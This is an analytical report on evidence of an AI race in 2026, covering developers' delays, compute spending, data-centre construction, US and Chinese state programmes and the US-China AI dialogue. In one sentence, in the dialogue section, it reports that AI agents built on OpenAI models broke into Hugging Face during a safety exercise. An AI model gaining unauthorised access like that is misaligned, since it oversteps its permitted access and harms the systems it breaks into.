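Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, and Tech Trenches inferred that investors did not see six weeks as a cost. Figures for the rise differ, apparently because they refer to different times of day. Tech Trenches reported about 7% for the morning, finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie gewinnt* (2026) 7.83% during trading, and the Associated Press 15.9% at the close, when the shares stood at $106.45.

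MSCI was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day. Funds that track an index have to buy the shares it contains, which pushes up their price, as Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* explains. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) adds that investors were expecting an announcement from Anthropic about encryption and speculating that its November revenue had been unusually good. Joining an index does not guarantee a rise. SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). But Anthropic's price was volatile anyway, ranging from about $74 to $123 in little more than a week, as *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026) reports.

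The price change is also a poor measure of the delay's cost because, if the S-1 described the same delay, investors knew about it before the shares were listed. If investors did reward the announcement, it would be a weaker signal, because even a developer unwilling to delay would have had a financial reason to make it.

#### A rough estimate

A likelihood ratio of about 2 seems reasonable for the whole episode, as would be the case if half of willing developers and a quarter of unwilling ones would have behaved as Anthropic did. Someone who began with a 20% chance that Anthropic would accept a real disadvantage to slow down should then move to about 33%. The delay, the staff moves and the essay belong to one decision, so giving each its own ratio and multiplying them would be a mistake. If an outside evaluator confirmed the dates, or if Anthropic extended the delay while a rival pulled ahead,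 a ratio of 5 might be justified, which would raise the 20% to about 56%.

### The limits that Altman and Brockman proposed

OpenAI also published a proposal on 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. It called for limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety techniques and human capabilities improved. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the model.

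They want to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely ones. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their closest approximation of a model's IQ.

Most of this is cheap talk. Tech Trenches notes that the proposal gave no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body, so nobody could catch OpenAI breaking the limits. Altman called it a "high-level idea" in a message reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI had already floated a cap on the annual growth of frontier capability in a May 2023 post on the governance of superintelligence, which Altman and Brockman wrote with a third author. The company then built far more capable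 models without such a cap.

OpenAI did accept one disadvantage by deciding to publish how its models' perplexity has improved over time. Rivals can use these figures to judge how fast it is progressing, and it can't take them back. But a company that believes it is ahead may be happy to show its progress. The figures would also be hard for outsiders to compare with another company's, because perplexity depends on the test text and on how each model divides words into fragments. Altman and Brockman also cited OpenAI's September pause, but that had been public for two months.

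Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that more careful developers don't fall behind, and they complain of making safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. A company that expects to slow down at times anyway would gain if its rivals had to do so too, which brings its interests closer to a regulator's. Crawford and Sobel's result suggests that closer interests make such statements more informative, so the post is better evidence that OpenAI would accept a rule binding everyone than that it would slow down alone.

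Even so, a developer that expected no such rule to pass could safely say the same. A company's private requests to legislators may reveal more. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches' description of the leaked text, the government could have halted a model only by going to a federal judge, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Six weeks later, Amodei was publicly proposing to block models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Anthropic may have changed its mind, but the draft is a reason to wait for the text of a bill before giving a public proposal much weight. Until OpenAI backs a bill with a specific limit, Altman and Brockman's post deserves a likelihood ratio only slightly above 1.

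## Reading capital expenditure

Between late September and mid-November 2026, press reports put Anthropic's planned spending on computing at $518 billion, $567 billion, $807 billion, $895.4 billion and $900.9 billion. The figures differ mainly in what they count. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Reuters took the $518 billion figure from a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus and reported that the company would owe about 80% of it however much computing it used. MarketWatch reached $807 billion by adding up deals on very different terms, some of which were only potential spending. On the day of the public filing, Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, used a figure $240 billion lower than MarketWatch's. The two highest figures are Anthropic's own totals. National Law Review's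 *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) notes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in arrangements without fixed amounts.

None of these totals shows what Anthropic will spend soon. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion, less than 8%, falls due in the year to September 2027. About half falls due after 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026).

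### How firm a figure is

It helps to sort spending figures by how easily the company could still change them.

| Kind of figure | Example | What could still change it |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | $210 billion by four companies in the third quarter of 2026 | Only the accounting method |
| Binding purchase or lease contract | Anthropic's $900.9 billion | Exit clauses, late delivery, renegotiation |
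| Company guidance | Amazon's $220 billion for 2026 | The next quarterly report |
| Multi-year ambition | OpenAI's $600 billion by 2030 | A change of mind |
| Press report of an internal plan | OpenAI's $750 billion or $856 billion | A change of mind, or an error in the report |

Contracts vary widely in how binding they are. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the terms of each large deal. Anthropic owes Google at least $114.5 billion and Amazon at least $110 billion, and it can leave only if the supplier commits a serious breach. Its deal with SpaceXAI is worth up to $120.5 billion, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods expire in January and March 2027. A headline total that combines these deals counts spending that can be cancelled as if it were owed.

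OpenAI's long-range plans are much less firm. The company told investors in February that it was aiming for $600 billion of computing by 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI pledges to pay full power costs for data centres*. In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported a 25% increase. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) then gave a figure of $856 billion, from a presentation dated the same month.

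An analyst at the broker Bernstein tried to check OpenAI's $750 billion plan against the contracts it had disclosed, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that these contracts implied spending of about $614 billion by 2030 if every contract ran to schedule. Unless OpenAI has large undisclosed contracts, at least $136 billion of the plan was only an intention. OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were $34 billion, according to accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. A report that OpenAI has raised its plan by another $100 billion should therefore hardly change anyone's view of the race.

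### What the four largest builders are spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta provide the best data series because they report capital expenditure every quarter. According to the Financial Times, they spent about $410 billion in 2025 and, after reporting first-quarter results, planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how the plans have changed since January. The figures below are in billions of dollars.

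| Company | 2026 plan in January | In July | In October | Spent in third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 | 78.7 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 | 45.2 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 | 210 |

The midpoint of the October range is about 78% above 2025 spending. The Financial Times put third-quarter spending at $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Nearly all of the gap between this and Fitzgerald's slightly higher figure comes from Amazon, for which Fitzgerald includes finance leases. The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so they would need to spend at least $205 billion in the fourth quarter to meet their plans.

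Company guidance for 2027 so far includes no figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely unless companies seriously pace AI development. *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026) reports that Bank of America's estimate goes as high as $1.163 trillion, which would exceed the companies' own cash by about $163 billion. These forecasts come from outsiders, so they deserve less weight than a company's own figure would.

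The four also no longer account for all the largest private builders. Finance.ua reports that SpaceX planned $88.1 billion of investment for 2026 and $278 billion for 2027 to expand its Colossus data centres in Tennessee. The second figure is larger than any of the four companies' plans for 2026. (State-funded programmes are a separate indicator.)

### Racing or meeting demand

A company without rivals would also build quickly if customers wanted more than it could supply. One way to separate demand from rivalry is to compare the growth in spending with the growth in the revenue most closely tied to it. The table shows both growth rates for the third quarter against a year earlier. The figures come from Fitzgerald, Finance.ua, Ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* and Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026).

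| Company | Growth in capital expenditure | Growth in related revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 114% | 103% (cloud) |
| Amazon | 118% | 39% (cloud) |
| Meta | 80% | 26% (all revenue) |
| Microsoft | about 30% | 48% (Azure, its cloud service) |

Microsoft and Alphabet appear to be trying to keep up with customer demand. Amazon and Meta increased their spending about three times as fast as the related revenue grew. Amazon may be building ahead of sales, since its chief executive expects the cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

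Cloud revenue overstates ordinary demand, though, because some of the customers are frontier developers. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and sell it computing, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) explains. If Anthropic buys more computing because it fears OpenAI, its suppliers report higher sales. Revenue from the developers' own customers is a better test of demand. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 1,368% from a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs rose 300%. At least for Anthropic, then, much of the demand for computing comes from paying customers.

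The best recent estimate of how a frontier developer divides its computing also comes from Anthropic's filing. Tom's Hardware calculates that, in the first half of 2026, at most 27% of Anthropic's computing bill went to serving paying customers, down from at most 44% a year earlier. At most 7% went to free use of Claude, and at least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. The split is partly an estimate because Anthropic doesn't publish the breakdown, and it may not hold for other developers.

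Anthropic also said in the filing that customers wanted more computing than it had, so it presumably gave up some sales by keeping two-thirds of its capacity for research and internal use. One would expect this of a company that fears falling behind, but a monopolist might do the same if better models earned enough later. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, so the research may have paid for itself.

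The filing contains more direct evidence of a race. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its success depends largely on continuing to develop the most capable models. Mowshowitz reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI. Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, wrote in Mint that the industry shares this belief and expects the first company with a fully self-improving model to pull permanently ahead. He doubts that the lead would be permanent, since rivals have kept overtaking one another. Companies that expect a permanent lead would still have a reason to spend heavily on research.

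High spending could also be a mistake. In *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (CBS News, 2026), an economist at Capital Economics said the major AI companies would need about $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s to sustain this investment, and he thought they were very unlikely to reach it. Companies can overbuild because they fear a rival or because they have all overestimated the market, and spending figures alone don't show which is happening.

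On balance, demand explains much of the growth in building, so treating the whole $725 billion as a measure of the race would substantially overestimate its intensity. The research share is better evidence of racing.

### If revenue falls

The two explanations predict different responses if customers start to spend less. A company that built to meet demand should order fewer chips and exit the contracts it can. A company in a race should keep ordering, borrow if necessary, and train models on the chips its customers no longer need. Total spending would be slow to show the difference because Anthropic, for example, must pay Google and Amazon minimum amounts either way.

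New orders and cancellable contracts would show it sooner. Once fully delivered, the SpaceXAI capacity will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month. If revenue fell in 2027 and Anthropic kept paying for this capacity and used it for training, demand would be a poor explanation for the spending. We would learn little from Anthropic keeping the contract while revenue is still growing.

Revenue had not fallen by the autumn of 2026, although *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports slower growth. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, then rose by 47% in the third, to $17.0 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent about $5 billion on short-term computing that quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic buys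 short-term capacity, which usually costs more, when demand exceeds what it has reserved, so the loss is consistent with ordinary demand.

Lenders may complicate the test. Free cash flow, roughly the cash left from operations after investment, was negative $45.2 billion for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta combined in the third quarter, compared with positive $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua. LaC News24 reports that those three companies plus Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months. If revenue fell, investors might refuse to provide more money even to a company determined to win, so a cut in spending would be weaker evidence against racing than continued spending would be for it.

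A shortage of computing capacity would also test how much developers value being ahead. Rajan expects that, if construction slows, investors will make companies use less of their capacity to develop models and more to serve paying customers. A developer that kept its research share while turning customers away would be giving up revenue to try to stay ahead.

### The slowdown in construction

US data-centre construction slowed in the third quarter of 2026. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) used satellite images to find when developers began putting up foundations and steel. Developers started 8.4 gigawatts (GW) of capacity from July to September, 28% less than the record 11.7 GW in the spring. The number of buildings started fell from 96 to 65.

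The drop was still small compared with the boom. Starts were 55% higher than a year earlier, and October was the second-biggest month on record, at 4.6 GW. Three very large buildings accounted for more than a third of October's total, so moving one project's start by a few weeks can noticeably change the figures. Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* also describes the delays and moratoria as real but only part of what is happening.

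Cleanview does not identify a cause, but shortages probably contributed. The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026) describes persistent bottlenecks in advanced chips and in power for data centres. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion because outside capacity arrived late.

Local opposition is the other likely cause. It disrupted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to a Data Center Watch count cited in The Business Times' *OpenAI announces changes to how it handles data centres*. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports that 16 projects stopped in the third quarter, and *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the halted investment at about $64 billion. The second-quarter count covers disrupted projects rather than stopped ones, so the figures don't form a trend.

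The elections of 3 November could cause a longer dip than the one in the third quarter, which preceded them. Voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and opposed the industry in all but one. Cleanview counts nine states whose governor or governor-elect has imposed or promised a pause, and these states hold 41% of planned US capacity. Most of the promised pauses would affect only projects that haven't started construction, which gave developers a reason to start building early and may help explain the busy October.

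There is little sign that concern about dangerous AI caused the slowdown. Hindustan Times' *The Election Day Revolt That Threatens America's AI Boom* reports that after the vote, senior leaders at OpenAI discussed lowering their expectations for 2027 capacity in response to voters. Days later, the company's finance chief said publicly that the expansion would go ahead, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. Construction would also be slow to reflect any new caution, since Cleanview notes that a data centre opening today reflects a decision made two years ago. Many of the third quarter's projects must have been in preparation before the summer's safety incidents.

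### How data centres help and hinder a halt

With every large data centre, more people stand to lose money if governments stop AI development. They include bondholders, chip makers and households whose savings have grown with technology shares. US shares lost about $2.5 trillion in value in one day on fears that the election would merely slow construction, according to The Indian Express. Capital Economics estimates that a 10% annual fall in AI spending would take about 0.1% off US economic growth, a modest loss but one politicians would notice.

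The size of the loss depends on what governments ban. If they banned only the training of more capable models, companies could still use their data centres to serve customers with existing ones, and much of the hardware would keep its value as long as demand exceeds supply. The loss also depends on when the halt comes, because the hardware ages fairly quickly. About 65% of Alphabet's technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. An owner would lose less from a halt near the end of that period, unless it had just replaced the equipment.

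Regions with many data centres have so far often opposed new ones. The Straits Times' *The great data centre slowdown has begun* reports that Texas, Georgia and Ohio hold more than 40% of planned US capacity, and that all three elected governors who had promised to pause or rein in construction. Local politicians may become more protective once the sites are open and paying taxes. Voters who oppose data centres may also not agree with campaigners for preventing superintelligence, since many object to electricity bills and water use. A pause on new buildings would still leave 65 GW in operation and 58 GW under construction.

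The same investment makes frontier computing easier to find. Cleanview, a private company, can use satellite images to track more than a thousand US data centres every month. One building for Anthropic in West Virginia will use 720 megawatts, about 7% of New York City's peak demand. Nobody could hide such a site from a government that wanted to limit large training runs. But verifying an agreement would require much more than locating buildings, because satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are training a model or serving customers, and they would miss the small clusters that the strictest proposals cover.

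Local opposition could weaken this advantage. ABI Research (2026) expects large training clusters to move to federal land, to remote sites with their own power, and to countries such as Canada, the Nordic states and the Gulf states. Inspectors could still find them, but more governments would have to agree to a halt.

These two effects act at different stages. The chance that prevention holds, p, is the chance that governments adopt a halt multiplied by the chance that the halt lasts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new investment lowers the chance of adoption from 0.20 to 0.15 and better monitoring raises the chance that the halt lasts from 0.50 to 0.70. Then p rises slightly, from 0.10 to 0.105. If the chance of adoption instead falls to 0.10, p falls to 0.07. The second case seems closer to late 2026, because investors can already lobby, while there is no agreement to monitor. A government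 that had already decided on a halt would have more reason to welcome computing being concentrated in large sites.

### What spending shows about safety

Heavy spending doesn't show that a developer will cut corners on safety. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) points out that Anthropic reserved computing capacity years ahead even as it delayed pretraining. A careful developer also needs chips to serve customers and do alignment research. If 95% of reckless developers and 85% of careful ones would sign such contracts, reckless developers would be only about 1.1 times as likely to sign, so a contract would be weak evidence of recklessness. The spending is evidence of confidence in the future of AI, which both kinds of developer share.

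Spending can show how much financial pressure a developer is under. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a full year of revenue at its third-quarter rate. But Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, and Observer reports that it expected another $84.6 billion from selling shares. Together, these would cover the year's commitments about three times over, so Anthropic can afford to delay a new model by several months if it wants to.

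OpenAI appears to have less financial room. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) summarises a report by The Information that the company is on course to burn $45 billion in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027. A company that depends on new investors has more reason to fear a quarter without a new product. Its accounts can't show whether it would shorten safety tests to avoid such a quarter; changes to its safety commitments are better evidence.

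## Reading national programmes and race rhetoric

Companies can race while their governments do not. A government that wanted to reach superintelligence before its rivals could pay for the work, pass laws to speed it up, and ban exports that would help them. These actions require sacrifices, so they are better evidence of intent than speeches about winning, which a government can usually make without giving anything up.

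It therefore helps to compare each statement with what the same government funded, legislated or banned. Public budget figures need to be read as carefully as corporate ones. A White House budget request is not binding, because Congress decides what agencies can spend. Officials can also announce totals that include donated computing or access to existing data.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Rendall and colleagues recount. This was an explicit call for a state race, but the commission only advises Congress and would not have had to find the money for the programme.

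The closest the government has publicly come to a project to build AGI is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. It drew comparisons with the Manhattan Project, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, but the Department of Energy, which leads it, wants to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade, as Zhang (2026) explains in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission* lists projects on the causes of chronic disease, electricity grid planning, and the design and testing of weapons components, including nuclear ones. None of these projects is an attempt to build AGI, though some are plainly military.

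Officials present Genesis as a contest with China. Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, quotes its director, Darío Gil: "The only thing we don't have a luxury on is time." The White House requested $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office to set up several supercomputers, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. In November 2026, the Senate Appropriations Committee proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. The four largest American data-centre builders spend that much in about five hours. Until Congress agreed on a final figure, the department was operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December.

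The larger totals for Genesis are harder to interpret. More than 15 agencies committed over $5 billion in July, but their contributions include datasets and research facilities as well as grants, according to *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), EIN Presswire's copy of the official announcement. FedScoop reports that companies have committed another $2.5 billion in forms such as computing and access to their models. The original Manhattan Project, which had a single aim, cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or at least $30 billion in today's money.

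The administration has also tried to cut related research. Its 2027 budget request would have cut the National Science Foundation, which funded much of the early work behind modern AI, from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* notes that the same request would have cut the Energy Department's Office of Science by 13%. Rendall and colleagues report that the government's effort to dismiss its probationary employees in early 2025 meant losing most of the federal staff who worked on AI. These are odd choices for a government that believes the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the world.

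But the US government may not need its own programme. American companies already spend far more on AI than Congress would, so the government could race by leaving them alone. Low public spending is therefore only modest evidence against a state race. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of governments racing to superintelligence would spend this little, as would 60% of governments that only wanted a strong AI industry. The likelihood ratio is 0.5, so someone who thought a US state race was 30% likely should lower that to about 18%.

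A secret programme would not appear in these budgets. Most members of Congress did not know about the original Manhattan Project, for example. But a modern version would need many of the best chips and researchers, and companies would notice losing them.

### Refusing to slow down

The White House titled its 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. Rendall and colleagues cite it as an example of critics of regulation invoking the danger of losing ground to competitors, and quote the administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". Removing rules goes beyond rhetoric, but it requires little sacrifice from the government unless something goes wrong. An administration that disliked regulation would remove them even without a Chinese rival, so it is hard to tell how much the race contributes.

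Trump's statements in September 2026 have the same problem, since he risked little by making them. After Amodei called for pacing, Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that it would let China catch up. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes him saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" and blaming "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI.

On 29 September, technology executives signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that they agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as intended. They also promised to try to stop their tools from hacking into other systems in unintended ways. The Accord places little burden on a company until an auditor finds a problem it would rather not fix. It may save companies money if it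 leads Congress to decide that a binding law is unnecessary. The Accord is therefore weak evidence of restraint, though it shows that the administration will accept some safety measures that don't slow development.

Trump also signed an executive order that day, The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in documents such as official letters, websites and reports, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). This makes official language a worse indicator of the government's goals, because mentions of superintelligence in federal documents would increase suddenly in the autumn of 2026 even if no official had changed any goal. From then on, a reader has to check whether an American document means superintelligence in the usual sense or ordinary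 AI software.

Trump announced the new Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and chose his intelligence director, Jay Clayton, to lead it, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports. Its stated task is to coordinate federal efforts so that America keeps leading the world in "Super Intelligence". Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, a Pentagon technology official and the head of the federal personnel office. The group looks more like a coordinating committee than the managers of a project to build something. It has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the proper role of government, and is expected to examine how companies report AI-related hacks and other incidents. If the 120 days run from the announcement,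 the report is due at the start of February 2027.

### What Washington forbids

Export controls are better evidence of rivalry than any of these statements, because they cost American companies sales and invite retaliation. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, so the administration accepted some risk to the summit.

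Trump reportedly postponed tougher chip limits. When reporters asked about divisions in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he replied, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". He also suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. The government had already allowed some sales of the older H200. Such sales are hard to reconcile with a determination to reach superintelligence first, unless officials thought the race would be over before the chips arrived.

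The chip controls do not show what the rivalry is about, either. A government might restrict chips to hold back a rival's weapons, surveillance or technology companies without thinking about superintelligence at all. The mixture of restrictions and exceptions fits this kind of competition better than a race to superintelligence, since a country competing for markets and military advantage can weigh chip restrictions against its other interests.

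### China's plans and Alibaba's roadmap

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence yet, partly because neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. They also point out that China isn't obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wanted to reach it first.

China's published plans mostly support them. The State Council's 2017 AI plan set a competitive goal, to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 was largely about using AI throughout the economy. One of its targets was more than 70% adoption of new kinds of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, which a government could meet with models well behind the frontier. Earlier in 2025, state investors had set up a national AI industry fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion). This was more than Congress was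 offering Genesis, but the fund was meant for investing in an industry, not for building AGI. Local governments and state banks also support AI companies, so the fund understates total state support.

The clearest Chinese ambition to build superintelligence comes from a company, Alibaba. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a roadmap in which AI would first learn from people, then act on their behalf, and finally improve itself and surpass them. Alibaba had already pledged 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, and Wu said it would spend more. The pledge is large, but Amazon spent more than that in a single quarter of 2026. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so it profits when customers believe that superintelligence is coming and will need enormous data centres. Its plans are evidence of the Chinese government's intentions only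 if the government gives the company chips, money or orders to carry them out.

The case that China is not racing has two weaknesses. First, a country that is behind can race by copying the leader, which needs no announcement and may look much like ordinary industrial policy. Second, most of the plans above date from 2025 or earlier, before the safety incidents and summits of 2026. The absence of a public Chinese programme is still some evidence against a race, because a large effort would have to take scarce advanced chips from companies that want them. That evidence would be stronger if outsiders could see how China allocates those chips.

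### How China answered the call for pacing

China's reaction to the American call for pacing was hostile. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused its supporters of "fearmongering", and Beijing likened the idea to something from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar. In the essay calling for pacing, Amodei had also written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world. Chinese officials may have objected to a plan that treated their success as the danger. Their response doesn't show that China has refused to slow down, or how it would answer a proposal for equal limits.

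The two governments took a friendlier tone once they were negotiating directly. Two weeks later, China called its AI dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). In November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to the state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). These statements are also easy to make and don't bind either government. A government that was behind in the race would gain from sounding responsible whether or not it meant to limit its own developers.

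### What the US-China dialogue has produced

At their September summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected it to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

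The warning channel was still vague in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after a warning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on.

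That second step could be difficult. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In July, hundreds of agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The United States would probably have had to report this under Triolo's threshold, but perhaps not under Chan's.

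The Shenzhen summit on 19 November added another promise. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but BigGo is a news aggregator, and relying on its report without an official text would be unwise. The meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, farming and Iran. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen, a consultant who thought farm trade was a much easier subject than AI or chips.

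None of this limits what either country can build. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Even a working channel would be weak evidence against a state race, because rivals in an arms race also want to avoid accidents. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles. If the two governments exchanged test results on their best AI models, that would be stronger evidence, because each would be revealing something its rival could use.

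### Whether talk of a race creates one

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The most dangerous fiction* (2026) that American interests have invented and spread almost the entire story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, add that some people telling the story probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating on purpose. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies. For example, Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, has called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", both of which would benefit his company. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain overstated a foreign threat.

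The story of a race could become true if enough people acted on it. American companies warn that China is close behind, and officials respond by rejecting safety rules and restricting chip exports. Chinese officials then have to guess whether Washington is really trying to reach superintelligence first. If they decide it is, they may start their own programme, which the American companies can cite as proof that their warnings were right.

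The usual reply is that the rivalry is real. Governments do not restrict profitable exports or threaten countermeasures over rhetoric alone, and both countries put public money into AI. McGuire also thinks China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. If so, China would have a reason to compete even if no American official mentioned a race.

These positions are more compatible than they look. The export controls and budgets are good evidence that the two countries compete over chips, industry and military power, but Ó hÉigeartaigh disputes the narrower claim that China is racing to superintelligence and expects lasting dominance from it, for which there is much less evidence. His argument is strongest on the early steps, where companies have clear motives and the administration does cite China when it rejects a slowdown. The last step, in which China responds with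 a superintelligence programme, has not visibly happened. In the autumn of 2026, China answered American speeches with its own and threatened countermeasures only over the chip rules, which suggests that US restrictions may intensify the rivalry more than Trump's rhetoric does.

An advocacy group can use this distinction. Trying to frighten legislators into supporting prevention by repeating that China is racing to superintelligence would be a mistake, because the same claim is the main argument against slowing down.

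### What would count as strong evidence

The table compares the main statements with what followed and lists who benefits from each claim.

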